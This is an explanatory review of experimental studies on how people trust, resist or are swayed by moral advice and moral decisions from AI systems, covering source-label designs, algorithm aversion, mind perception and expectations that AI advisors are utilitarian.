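# Experimental evidence on how people accept and resist moral advice from AI

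## How acceptance of AI moral advice is defined and measured

AI moral advice is a recommendation from an artificial intelligence system about what someone morally ought to do, with or without reasons. Today it comes mostly from large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user might ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague, or whether to break a promise when a better offer comes along. Philosophers and psychologists use the term artificial moral advisor for an AI system designed or used to help people make ethical decisions.

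In experiments, people report trusting AI less than humans on moral questions, yet their own moral judgments move toward what the AI recommends. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found both in the same participants. Whether these findings conflict depends on what acceptance means and how the experiments measure it.

### Four meanings of acceptance

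Accepting AI in moral matters can mean letting a machine make the decision. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews research on machines in this position, including systems that contribute to decisions about who gets a kidney transplant or who goes to jail. *Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 30,994 people in 35 countries to study willingness to delegate socially important roles to AI. In these cases the machine need not advise anyone, and the people affected by the decision may never deal with it.

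Stated trust is what people report about an advisor's trustworthiness, reliability or authority. Someone who would never let an AI make a decision might still trust it as an advisor. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had participants rate an advisor's trustworthiness and reliability on sliders. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants how much moral authority the advisor had, on a scale from 0 to 6.

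Acceptance can also mean changing one's mind. The judgment shift is the difference that advice makes to people's moral judgments. Researchers calculate it from the judgments themselves, so it can appear in people who sincerely deny any influence. Acting on the advice is a further step, since someone may become convinced that he ought to return an overpayment and still keep the money.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A person can oppose AI judges, rate ChatGPT a poor moral guide, answer a dilemma differently after reading its advice, and behave as before. Psychologists have usually treated perceived trustworthiness as something that helps produce trust, which is why Landes and colleagues find it surprising when trustworthiness ratings do not match shifts in judgment. Some studies also ask participants whether they would follow an advisor in future. The answer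 is a prediction about oneself, so it belongs with stated trust rather than behaviour.

### Deference and persuasion by reasons

Suppose a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong. Her assertion, offered as grounds for believing it, is moral testimony. Moral deference is adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it, without seeing the reasons for it yourself. You would be deferring to your friend if you adopted her view because she is the most conscientious person you know. Suppose instead that she describes how a factory farm keeps its pigs, and you conclude that a cheap dinner does not justify that treatment. You may be trusting her about the facts, but you made the moral judgment yourself and would not need to abandon it if you later lost respect for her.

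People can change their minds partly because of the reasons given and partly because of who gave them. Landes and colleagues count this as deference whenever the testimony carries considerable weight. Philosophers disagree about whether moral deference is ever appropriate. Deference is also hard to identify in experiments, because a person who defers and a person who understands the reasons may give exactly the same answer on a questionnaire.

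Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as whether advice persuades more when the advisor seems better, and whether a bare recommendation persuades as well as one with reasons attached. Neither sign is decisive. People might ignore an advisor's reputation and still defer, for instance by going along with any recommendation that looks sensible. Reasons can also make advice look respectable to a reader who never weighs them. Krügel and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and people may accept any recommendation that gets them out of one. On that account, neither trust in the advisor nor the quality of the argument explains much of the advice's influence.

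### Sacrificial and everyday dilemmas

Most of the early experiments used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, which comes from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger.

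Utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by the total good they do, favours saving the five in both versions. Deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Its Kantian form forbids using a person merely as a means, and pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley. Pulling the switch is harder to condemn on those grounds, because the plan would work just as well if nobody were on the side track. The dilemmas appeal to experimenters because they offer two clear answers, each backed by a respectable theory, and a chatbot can argue for either.

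Few people will ever face such a choice, and fewer will consult a chatbot about it. In one everyday dilemma that Landes and colleagues used, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In another, a favourite band is playing on the night of a birthday party that the person has promised to attend. These dilemmas involve a conflict between self-interest and consideration for others rather than between two ethical theories. Results from one kind of dilemma may not carry over to the other, because people probably have firmer views about everyday promises than about footbridge cases, and more practice in justifying what they want to do.

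Studies also differ in how participants answer. Trolley studies often ask for a yes or no and report the percentage who approve of the act. Landes and colleagues used a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one) and reported shifts in slider points. A shift of 20 percentage points is not equivalent to a shift of 20 slider points, because the first requires people to switch between yes and no, while the second can come from many people moving a little without crossing the midpoint.

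### Source labels, comparison groups and repeated questions

Researchers isolate the effect of the advisor's identity by keeping the wording of the advice the same and changing the source label, which is what they tell participants about who wrote it. In one of the experiments by Landes and colleagues, half the participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT and half that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. ChatGPT had written all of it. Because only the label varies, it must be responsible for any difference in how the two groups respond.

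The method measures how people react to what they believe about the source of advice. It does not test whether humans and machines would in practice give equally good advice. The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. A philosopher with a doctorate, an anonymous "moral advisor" and a stranger from the same survey panel set different standards. If the human adviser is described as a philosopher, a preference for human over AI advice may reflect how people view philosophers rather than humans in general.

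Researchers can measure the judgment shift in two ways. They can randomly assign people to different advice and compare the groups' answers, or they can ask each person the same question before and after the advice. The before-and-after design is common in research on numerical estimates, where researchers use it to calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 and revises the guess to 149, they have moved 6 pounds out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 30%. Moral advice seldom permits this calculation because it is usually not a number. To place "Keep your promise to your uncle" on a slider, researchers would have to assume that it means the far end.

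Asking people for their judgment both before and after they receive advice shows who changed their answer and in which direction, which a comparison of group averages can hide. However, some people repeat their first answer to look consistent, while others change it because they have had longer to think, and would have done so without any advice. The size of a shift can also depend on where a person starts. Someone who begins at 45 on a scale from −50 to 50 can move 5 points in one direction and 95 in the other, so equally forceful advice in opposite directions could produce very unequal shifts.

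Resolving many of these doubts requires a control group that answers the question without advice. Suppose that 70% of people approve of an act after reading advice in favour of it, and 30% approve after reading advice against it. If people were randomly assigned to read one or the other and the groups are large, the advice clearly affected their answers. But working out how much each piece of advice contributed to the 40-point gap requires knowing how many people would have approved with no advice.

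| Approval with no advice | Effect of advice in favour | Effect of advice against |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +40 points | none |
| 50% | +20 points | −20 points |
| 65% | +5 points | −35 points |
| 80% | −10 points | −50 points |

Every row is consistent with approval rates of 70% after advice in favour and 30% after advice against. If *b* is the percentage who approve without advice, the advice in favour adds 70 − *b* points and the advice against removes *b* − 30. These effects sum to 40 points for any value of *b*, so *b* can't be determined from the gap. In the last row, the advice in favour lowered approval.

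Krügel and colleagues ran eight experimental groups, and all eight received advice, so the study has no baseline for how people judge without it. Other research finds that most people oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had more effect than the advice not to. That is a reasonable guess, but the other research used different samples and wordings.

### Anchoring, demand effects and null results

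Even in a study with a control group, judgments can shift without anyone accepting the advice. A similar effect is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a value they have just seen, even when they know it is arbitrary. Reading a sentence that endorses the sacrifice seconds before the question could likewise sway participants by making one answer more prominent. Researchers could test for this by showing some participants the same sentence, presented as the outcome of a coin toss. If their judgments shifted just as much, the shift would have little to do with the sentence being advice.

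Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researcher wants and respond accordingly. The before-and-after design is especially prone to them, because participants who see the same question again with advice attached can easily guess the purpose of the study. Cover stories help by hiding that purpose. In one experiment, for example, Landes and colleagues told participants that they were rating an experimental chatbot so that its makers could improve it. Decisions that cost participants money also help, because participants then have to give up money to please the researcher.

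The claim that people follow AI and human advice equally usually rests on a non-significant difference, meaning one that chance could easily produce if the label had no effect. Suppose that 70 of 100 people follow advice labelled as human, and 62 of 100 follow the same advice labelled as AI. The 8-point difference is not significant, but the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 5 points in the AI's favour to about 21 points in the human's. Because that range includes a large human advantage as well as no difference, the result does not show that people follow both equally.

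Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two effects are practically equal. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. With approval rates like these, a study would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing such a test, even if the label made no difference. Few experiments on moral advice have samples close to that size. Landes and colleagues describe participants in their first study as "equally persuaded" by humans and LLMs based on non-significant results from 189 people.

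### Advice-taking and attitudes to algorithms

Research on advice long predates research on chatbots, and its most reliable finding is that people underuse advice. When estimating a number, people would usually be most accurate if they averaged their own guess with that of a randomly chosen other person, giving each a weight of 50%. They typically move only about 30 to 35% of the way toward the other person's guess. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and a common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's.

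Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. These results don't concern moral judgment, where there is usually no agreed correct answer, but they suggest that if people think less of AI as a moral advisor, its advice should move them less.

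Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm's output is identical or equally good. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the 2015 control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose it more often than a human forecast. Later writers have nonetheless cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

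Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency and named it algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice under one of two labels. They gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected aversion. The preference was weaker among professional forecasters and when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

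Two large reviews have tried to reconcile the findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which they think is often an artifact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it outperforms humans and when the task does not require attention to the individual. That review covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. For example, people preferred AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, where they want someone to consider their own case. This framework would probably predict aversion to moral advice from AI, since few people regard machines as better judges of right and wrong, and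 most moral problems depend on the details of someone's life.

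## Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Much of the evidence that people do not want AI involved in moral matters comes from studies in which a machine makes a decision rather than gives advice. The best known are the nine in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), published four years before the release of ChatGPT. In most of them, participants read about a human or a machine with the power to make a life-or-death decision and rated how acceptable that was. These ratings measure whether people approve of machines making such decisions, but not whether a machine's advice would change their minds.

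### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

Bigman and Gray recruited people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In Studies 1 to 6, each participant read about one randomly chosen decider and rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for the decider to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether someone should forbid it from making them. The permissibility rating is the average of these three ratings, with the last one reversed.

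In Study 1, either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model. Study 2 concerned parole, decided either by a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, or by CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions.

Study 3 described Jason, a child with a damaged spinal cord who will probably be paralysed for life. Surgery could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In Study 4, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire a missile, which misses the man and kills four children.

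| Study | Decision | Recruited | Human | Machine | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Surgery, patient dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Drone strike, children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| 4, repeated | Same, without the descriptions of compassion | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 5 | Drone strike, both outcomes | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 | about 1.5 |
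| 6 | Surgery, patient recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, and by that standard the aversion is large in most of the scenarios. (The value for Study 5 is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.) Bigman and Gray define aversion as approving of a machine less than of a human, so people can be averse to a machine without opposing it outright. The average rating for the self-driving car was only slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

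The wording of some scenarios also favoured the human. The parole scenario described victims' emotional testimony as important and compared a calculating machine with a panel of experts. In Studies 3 and 4, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while the human had a great capacity for it. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone study without these descriptions. The gap shrank only a little, so the wording cannot explain most of it.

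### Aversion when the outcome is good

Study 5 tested whether people object to machine deciders simply because they expect them to make worse decisions. It added a successful drone strike, which kills the terrorist and causes minor injuries to a few civilians. Participants rated both deciders higher when the strike succeeded, by 0.71 points on average. The gap between colonel and machine was 1.63 points, so who decided mattered more than twice as much as whether the missile killed the terrorist or four children. The gap did not differ significantly between good and bad outcomes.

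Minor injuries are a harm, so in Study 6 the surgery succeeds completely and Jason regains control of his body. Participants still rated HealthComp lower than Dr. Jones. Its rating of 2.71 was about the same as the 2.81 that other participants had given the doctor in Study 3, where his patient died.

The aversion therefore does not depend on a bad outcome, but a single success is weak evidence of how often a decider gets things right. Participants rated whether HealthComp should make decisions of this kind, and someone could be glad that Jason recovered but still expect the machine to make a bad decision for the next child.

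### Perceived lack of mind

Bigman and Gray explain this aversion by arguing that people think a moral decision requires a complete mind. Earlier research suggests that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. Experience is the capacity to feel, including pain, fear and compassion. People credit machines with some agency and almost no experience. If they think a decider must be able to understand what it is doing and feel something for the people affected, a machine will seem unfit to decide because it has too little of both capacities.

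The ratings fit this description of how people see machines. In Study 2, participants scored CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee received 3.88 and 3.70. To find out whether these perceptions could account for the aversion, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the decider on permissibility into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through agency + effect through experience

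The part of the effect that runs through agency is how much lower people rate the machine's agency, multiplied by how strongly agency ratings predict permissibility after controlling for the type of decider and its perceived experience. In Study 2, the human's advantage in permissibility was about 1.6 points. About 0.8 of that ran through agency and 0.2 through experience, and the remaining 0.6 was a direct effect that perceived mind did not explain. In Study 4, experience carried about 0.9 of a 1.3-point advantage and agency only 0.2. In Study 6, the part that ran through experience was not statistically significant. Perceived mind was consistently linked to permissibility, but it is unclear whether agency or experience matters more.

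A mediation analysis of this kind also cannot establish that people reject the machine because they see less mind in it. Participants were randomly assigned a type of decider, so the type of decider caused the differences in both sets of ratings, but they were not randomly assigned to see more or less mind in HealthComp. A person who dislikes computers may give HealthComp low marks on every question, which would produce the same correlation. People may also decide that a machine should not be operating on children and then justify this by saying that it cannot think. In Study 3, participants appear to have rated permissibility, the supposed effect, before they rated mind, the supposed cause.

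Other beliefs that go with perceived mind, such as whether anyone can hold the decider to account, could also explain the permissibility ratings. The analysis also has trouble separating the effect of perceived experience from the effect of being a machine, because almost every participant gave the machines the lowest possible rating for experience. The results still give the theory some support, because perceived mind was related to permissibility, and finding no relation would have counted against the theory.

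Experiments that change the perceived mind directly give better evidence. In a further experiment with 485 people, Bigman and Gray described Colonel Jones as having high or low agency and high or low experience. High agency raised his permissibility rating from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind affects who people think should make moral decisions, at least among humans. Each effect is about half a point, much smaller than the gap between colonel and machine in Study 5. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) reports that, in similar manipulations with bots, greater perceived agency made people trust a bot more in an economic game and greater perceived experience made them more generous to it. Neither game measured whether people would let a bot make a moral decision.

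### Advisory roles, emotional voices and expertise

The last three studies used the case of Jason's surgery again to test ways of reducing the aversion. The 100 participants in Study 7 chose who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people were thus willing to give the machine a role as long as a human had the final say.

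This is the closest that Bigman and Gray came to studying AI advice, but no participant received any. Nobody could choose a doctor advised by a second doctor, so the 64 may have valued a second opinion more than a machine's opinion in particular. The study also didn't measure trust. Myers and Everett found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones.

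Study 8 tested the effect of making the machine seem more capable of feeling. The 240 participants heard a recording in which HealthComp either spoke in a flat computer voice and called itself devoid of emotion, or spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily explain.

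This result is disappointing if perceived experience matters as much as the theory implies. Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out, since the mediation analysis found a positive effect through perceived mind and a negative effect through other routes. They suspect the negative effect came from the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at machines that seem almost human, but they did not measure unease. A simpler possibility is that the recording was unconvincing, since HealthComp scored under 2 out of 5 for experience even with the expressive voice.

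Expertise had a much larger effect, but only when people chose between a doctor and a machine. In the first part of Study 9, 201 people had to choose between Dr. Jones and a machine called HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and Dr. Jones's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp and 28% chose the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions went wrong five times as often.

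In the second part, 482 people rated only one decider, after reading that the average doctor succeeds 75% of the time. A success rate of 95% now made no significant difference, and the machine again received lower ratings than the doctor, 2.49 against 2.94. The high success rate did not help Dr. Jones either, so participants may have found the figure hard to appreciate without a rival to compare it with. This gap is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, much smaller than in the driving and parole studies. (The paper prints an effect size of 0.34 for it, on a measure called partial eta squared, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.03.)

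Only 7% chose HealthComp when it and the doctor had equal success rates. This shows that the preference for the doctor was widespread, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. Study 9 suggests that many people will give up this preference when they can see how many more patients would die because of it.

### The appearance of the machine

Research on robots suggests that people's reactions also depend on what kind of machine they imagine. Bertram Malle and colleagues had earlier found that people blame a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for doing nothing, but blame a robot more for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether this depends on the robot's appearance. Participants read a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine, where a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI can save four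 miners by sacrificing a fifth. The robot's description was always the same, but some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one.

In Experiment 1 (633 people), participants who read a neutrally worded story blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing (48 against 28, on a slider that ended at "the most blame possible"). They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31 against 24). They treated the humanoid robot like the human, blaming it about 10 points more for acting. Malle and colleagues propose that people see a mechanical-looking robot as rational and utilitarian, and so expect it to make the sacrifice.

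The evidence for this is fairly weak. When the researchers compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (*p* = .11). The pattern did not replicate in Experiment 2 (941 participants), where people blamed even the mechanical robot more for acting. It returned in Experiment 3 (423 participants), but the contrast between the human and the mechanical robot fell just short of significance (*p* = .08).

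Looking more human does not reliably make a robot seem more moral either. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), participants rated how moral various pictured agents were. The human ranked first and a robot labelled "Ishiguro" ranked last, presumably one of roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike androids. Blame and perceived morality also differ from whether people think a machine should be allowed to decide. Someone can think a robot made the right choice in the mine and still want a human to make such decisions.

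### Later studies and the arrival of chatbots

More recent work has found the same preference for humans in some moral decisions and no preference in others. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In one, participants read about a patient who had been in a coma for five years and would probably never wake. They approved less of turning off his life support when a robot doctor did it than when a human doctor did. This difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive, and also when a conscious patient had asked to die.

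Laakasuo and colleagues argue that this counts against the mind-perception theory, because a machine lacks a mind whatever it decides, so people should approve less of all its decisions. But they asked whether the decision was right, while Bigman and Gray asked whether the decider should be making it. A person may be relieved that the robot kept Andy alive and still think that it should not have made the decision. The result does show that people don't condemn everything a machine does in a moral situation.

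The researchers also found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the disapproval. Engineers could do more about these doubts than about the AI's absence of feeling. All the studies were preregistered, but Laakasuo and colleagues call them exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

Their findings also complicate the hopeful result of Study 7, because approval of withdrawing life support fell even when the AI only recommended it and a human decided. People may welcome a machine adviser in general but object once they learn that it advised letting a patient die.

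Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish between making moral rules and enforcing them. In their fifth study, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, where 100 meant the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 34 when the job was to set the company's standards, and 47 when it was to apply standards the company had already adopted.

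Those who read about enforcement more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). Those who read about setting the standards more often wrote that moral situations need a human (52% against 33%). According to the paper's abstract, consumers rate AI above humans at enforcement, which fits its earlier studies of whether people would buy from such companies. But in this more direct comparison, 47 is too close to the midpoint to indicate a preference.

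The score of 34 suggests that in 2026, after several years of widely available chatbots, people still preferred a human to make moral decisions. It cannot show whether the preference has weakened, because Nyilasy and colleagues used a different scenario and scale from Bigman and Gray. Some weakening is plausible, since exposure to good moral advice from an AI appears to ease the aversion. To measure it, researchers would need to put the 2018 scenarios and questions to a comparable new sample. Even then, new participants might imagine a different machine when they read the name CompNet than participants did in 2018.

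## Lower trust in AI advisors that give the same advice as humans

Myers and Everett studied machines that advise rather than machines that decide. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. In Studies 1 and 2, the advisors gave identical advice whether they were labeled as human or AI. Studies 3a and 3b removed the labels and asked participants which advisors seemed most like a machine.

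### Trust ratings for human and AI advisors

In Study 1, some participants read that experts with extensive training could help people with moral dilemmas, and others read the same about artificial moral advisors that use advances in machine learning. They then read a sacrificial dilemma and gave their own judgment before seeing any advice. In the crying baby dilemma, a group is hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and a man can save them only by smothering a baby whose cries would give them away. In the hospital dilemma, poisonous gas is flowing into a room with six patients, and someone can redirect it into a room where it will kill one soldier. Killing the baby is a means of saving the others, as in the footbridge case, while the soldier's death is a side effect, as in the switch case.

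The utilitarian advisor supported the killing because it "would bring about better consequences overall". The non-utilitarian advisor opposed it, saying that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They then saw a second advisor with the same source label, who gave the opposite kind of advice about the other kind of dilemma.

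Study 2 kept the dilemmas in which killing is a means and added two about impartiality, the utilitarian demand to give everyone's interests equal weight. In one, a father who has saved money for charity can give it to a malaria fund that would save many children abroad, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor recommended the malaria fund, and the other advisor appealed to special duties toward people close to us.

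| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,008 | 1,030 |
| Dilemmas | Killing as a means; killing as a side effect | Killing as a means; impartiality |
| Human or AI advisor | Human trusted more | Human trusted more |
| Utilitarian or non-utilitarian advisor | Utilitarian trusted less when killing was a means, more when it was a side effect | Utilitarian trusted less in both kinds of dilemma |
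| Does the human advantage depend on the type of advice? | Not significantly (*p* = .059) | Not significantly (*p* = .129) |

The published test statistics imply that participants trusted human advisors more than AI advisors by about 0.4 standard deviations in each study. That is roughly a quarter of the gaps that Bigman and Gray found for machines that drive cars or decide on parole, though Bigman and Gray asked different questions. Participants were also less willing to trust the AI advisors on other issues, and they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. But they tended to rate the AI advisors' trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

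The human advisors in these studies were trained experts, which sets a high standard for the AI. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) found in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted people distant from them. They measured general trust rather than trust in moral advice, but an AI moral advisor might likewise compare better with a stranger than with an expert.

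Trust depended more on whether participants agreed with the advice than on who gave it. When agreement was one standard deviation higher, trust was about half a standard deviation higher, while the human label added 0.1 to 0.3. Agreement also explains part of the distrust of utilitarian advisors. In Study 1, 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, but only 42% when it was a means, and they trusted utilitarian advisors more in the first case. After Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people still trusted non-utilitarian advisors more in both kinds of sacrificial dilemma, but no longer in the dilemmas about impartiality. One explanation, from earlier research on humans, is that people who refuse to sacrifice anyone seem more committed to those around them.

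People trusted AI advisors less than human ones, and in most of the dilemmas they trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones, but there is no sign that utilitarian advice reduced trust in AI advisors more than it reduced trust in human ones. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the University of Kent's summary of this research, says that people trust AI advisors less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles", but the data do not support the "particularly".

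If anything, the utilitarian recommendation to kill in Study 2's sacrificial dilemmas reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors, after accounting for agreement with the advice. Myers and Everett rarely found a difference in how people saw human and AI advisors who gave utilitarian advice. They suggest that AI advisors could therefore be useful for raising options that a human would be reluctant to mention for fear of seeming callous.

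### Expectations that AI is utilitarian

In Study 2, participants rated how surprising they found the advice. Their ratings indicate that they expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian than human advisors.

Study 3b (377 participants) approached the same question without labels. In its dilemma, a masked man has planted a bomb in a small company and tells an employee, James, that he will stop the countdown if James kills a colleague at random. Killing one would save five. Two further versions made one change each. In one the employee was a woman called Julie, which should make no moral difference, and in the other the killing would save about 1,000 people. Participants saw how four advisors answered all three versions:

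| Advisor | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never utilitarian | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Responds to the number saved | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Responds to who decides | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

After rating how much they trusted each advisor, participants learned that at least one of them was based on AI and guessed which. Almost half (48.5%) chose the advisor who always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Participants most often picked the advisor who never recommended killing as the human (38.2%).

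Of all the advisors, participants also most trusted the one who never recommended killing. They agreed about as often with the advisor who changed his answer to save 1,000 people, but trusted him less. They seem to value predictability in an advisor, even over a change of mind that many of them would consider reasonable. They least trusted the advisor who changed his answer for Julie.

Myers and Everett conclude that people distrust AI advisors because they expect them to be rigidly utilitarian rather than erratic. Study 3a (189 participants) does not fit that conclusion well. It used the crying baby dilemma and included no advisor who was always utilitarian, and participants thought the erratic advisor was the most likely to be a machine. So people may see AI as both coldly calculating and unreliable, and which view they apply may depend on the advisors they are shown.

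One obvious reason people expect AI to be utilitarian is that they believe machines feel almost nothing. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reviews research finding that people also think AI lacks a grasp of context. A machine like that would count the lives on each side and ignore everything else.

This expectation could mean that an AI advisor loses trust whichever advice it gives. Utilitarian advice tends to lower trust in it. Non-utilitarian advice surprises people, and participants in Study 2 placed less trust in advisors whose advice surprised them. However, people also find advice surprising when they think it is wrong, so the surprise itself may do little to lower trust.

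Meeting the expectation may even help an advisor look competent. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) measured trust in an advisor's capacities and trust in its morals separately, on scales from 0 to 7. Robots that recommended action scored higher on capacity than humans who did so (5.15 against 4.66). When the advice was to do nothing, humans scored higher (4.19 against 3.86), though chance could explain that difference. Utilitarian advice in a sacrificial dilemma is usually advice to act, so these ratings may reflect the same idea of what machines are good at. Myers and Everett asked only one question about how trustworthy the advisor was, so their measure cannot distinguish doubts about an AI's competence from doubts about its morals.

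### Expected disagreement after agreement

Myers and Everett asked participants to imagine consulting the same advisor about a different moral problem, and whether they expected its advice to match their own view. Agreeing with the advisor's earlier advice raised participants' expectations of future agreement, but less so when the advisor was an AI than when it was a human. Participants may have thought the AI had reached the right answer by luck.

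People who doubt that an AI understands morality have some reason to discount its good answers. An advisor that agrees with you because it understands what matters in a case will probably agree with you about the next one too. If it agrees by accident, one match is no evidence that it will agree again.

The paper also reports that the more people agreed with the AI, the more they expected to disagree with it later. But the test shows only that agreement had a different effect for human and AI advisors. That would also be true if agreement led people to expect more agreement in future with both, but with a smaller increase for the AI. The evidence for a difference was fairly weak in Study 1 (*p* = .031) and much stronger in Study 2 (*p* < .001).

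*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military decisions, found that participants who received advice from an AI often refused to give it credit even when it matched their own thinking. One accepted that the system probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Another called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. Participants who followed the recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. These comments fit the idea that giving good advice does little to improve an AI's reputation. But people who were influenced by the advice and did not want to attribute their decision to a computer would probably say the same things.

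### Differences between countries

Myers and Everett's participants all lived in one country. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, by Scott Claessens and colleagues, extended the comparison to 12 countries and found that people generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which average general trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. The paper cautions that such figures may partly reflect who took part, how people in different countries use rating scales, and whether the questions mean the same thing in translation.

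A country's trust in AI is also weak evidence about the gap between its trust in human and AI advisors. If Malaysians use the top of the scale more freely, they may rate human advisors higher as well, and the gap could be the same as in Spain. Comparing the two kinds of advisor within each country largely removes the effect of such habits.

Even so, differences between countries in the size of the gap are hard to detect. The study had 6,896 participants, or about 575 per country on average. If half of them rated each kind of advisor, the study would almost certainly detect a gap as large as the British one in every country. But it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries' gaps only if they differed by about a third of a standard deviation, which is nearly the size of the British gap.

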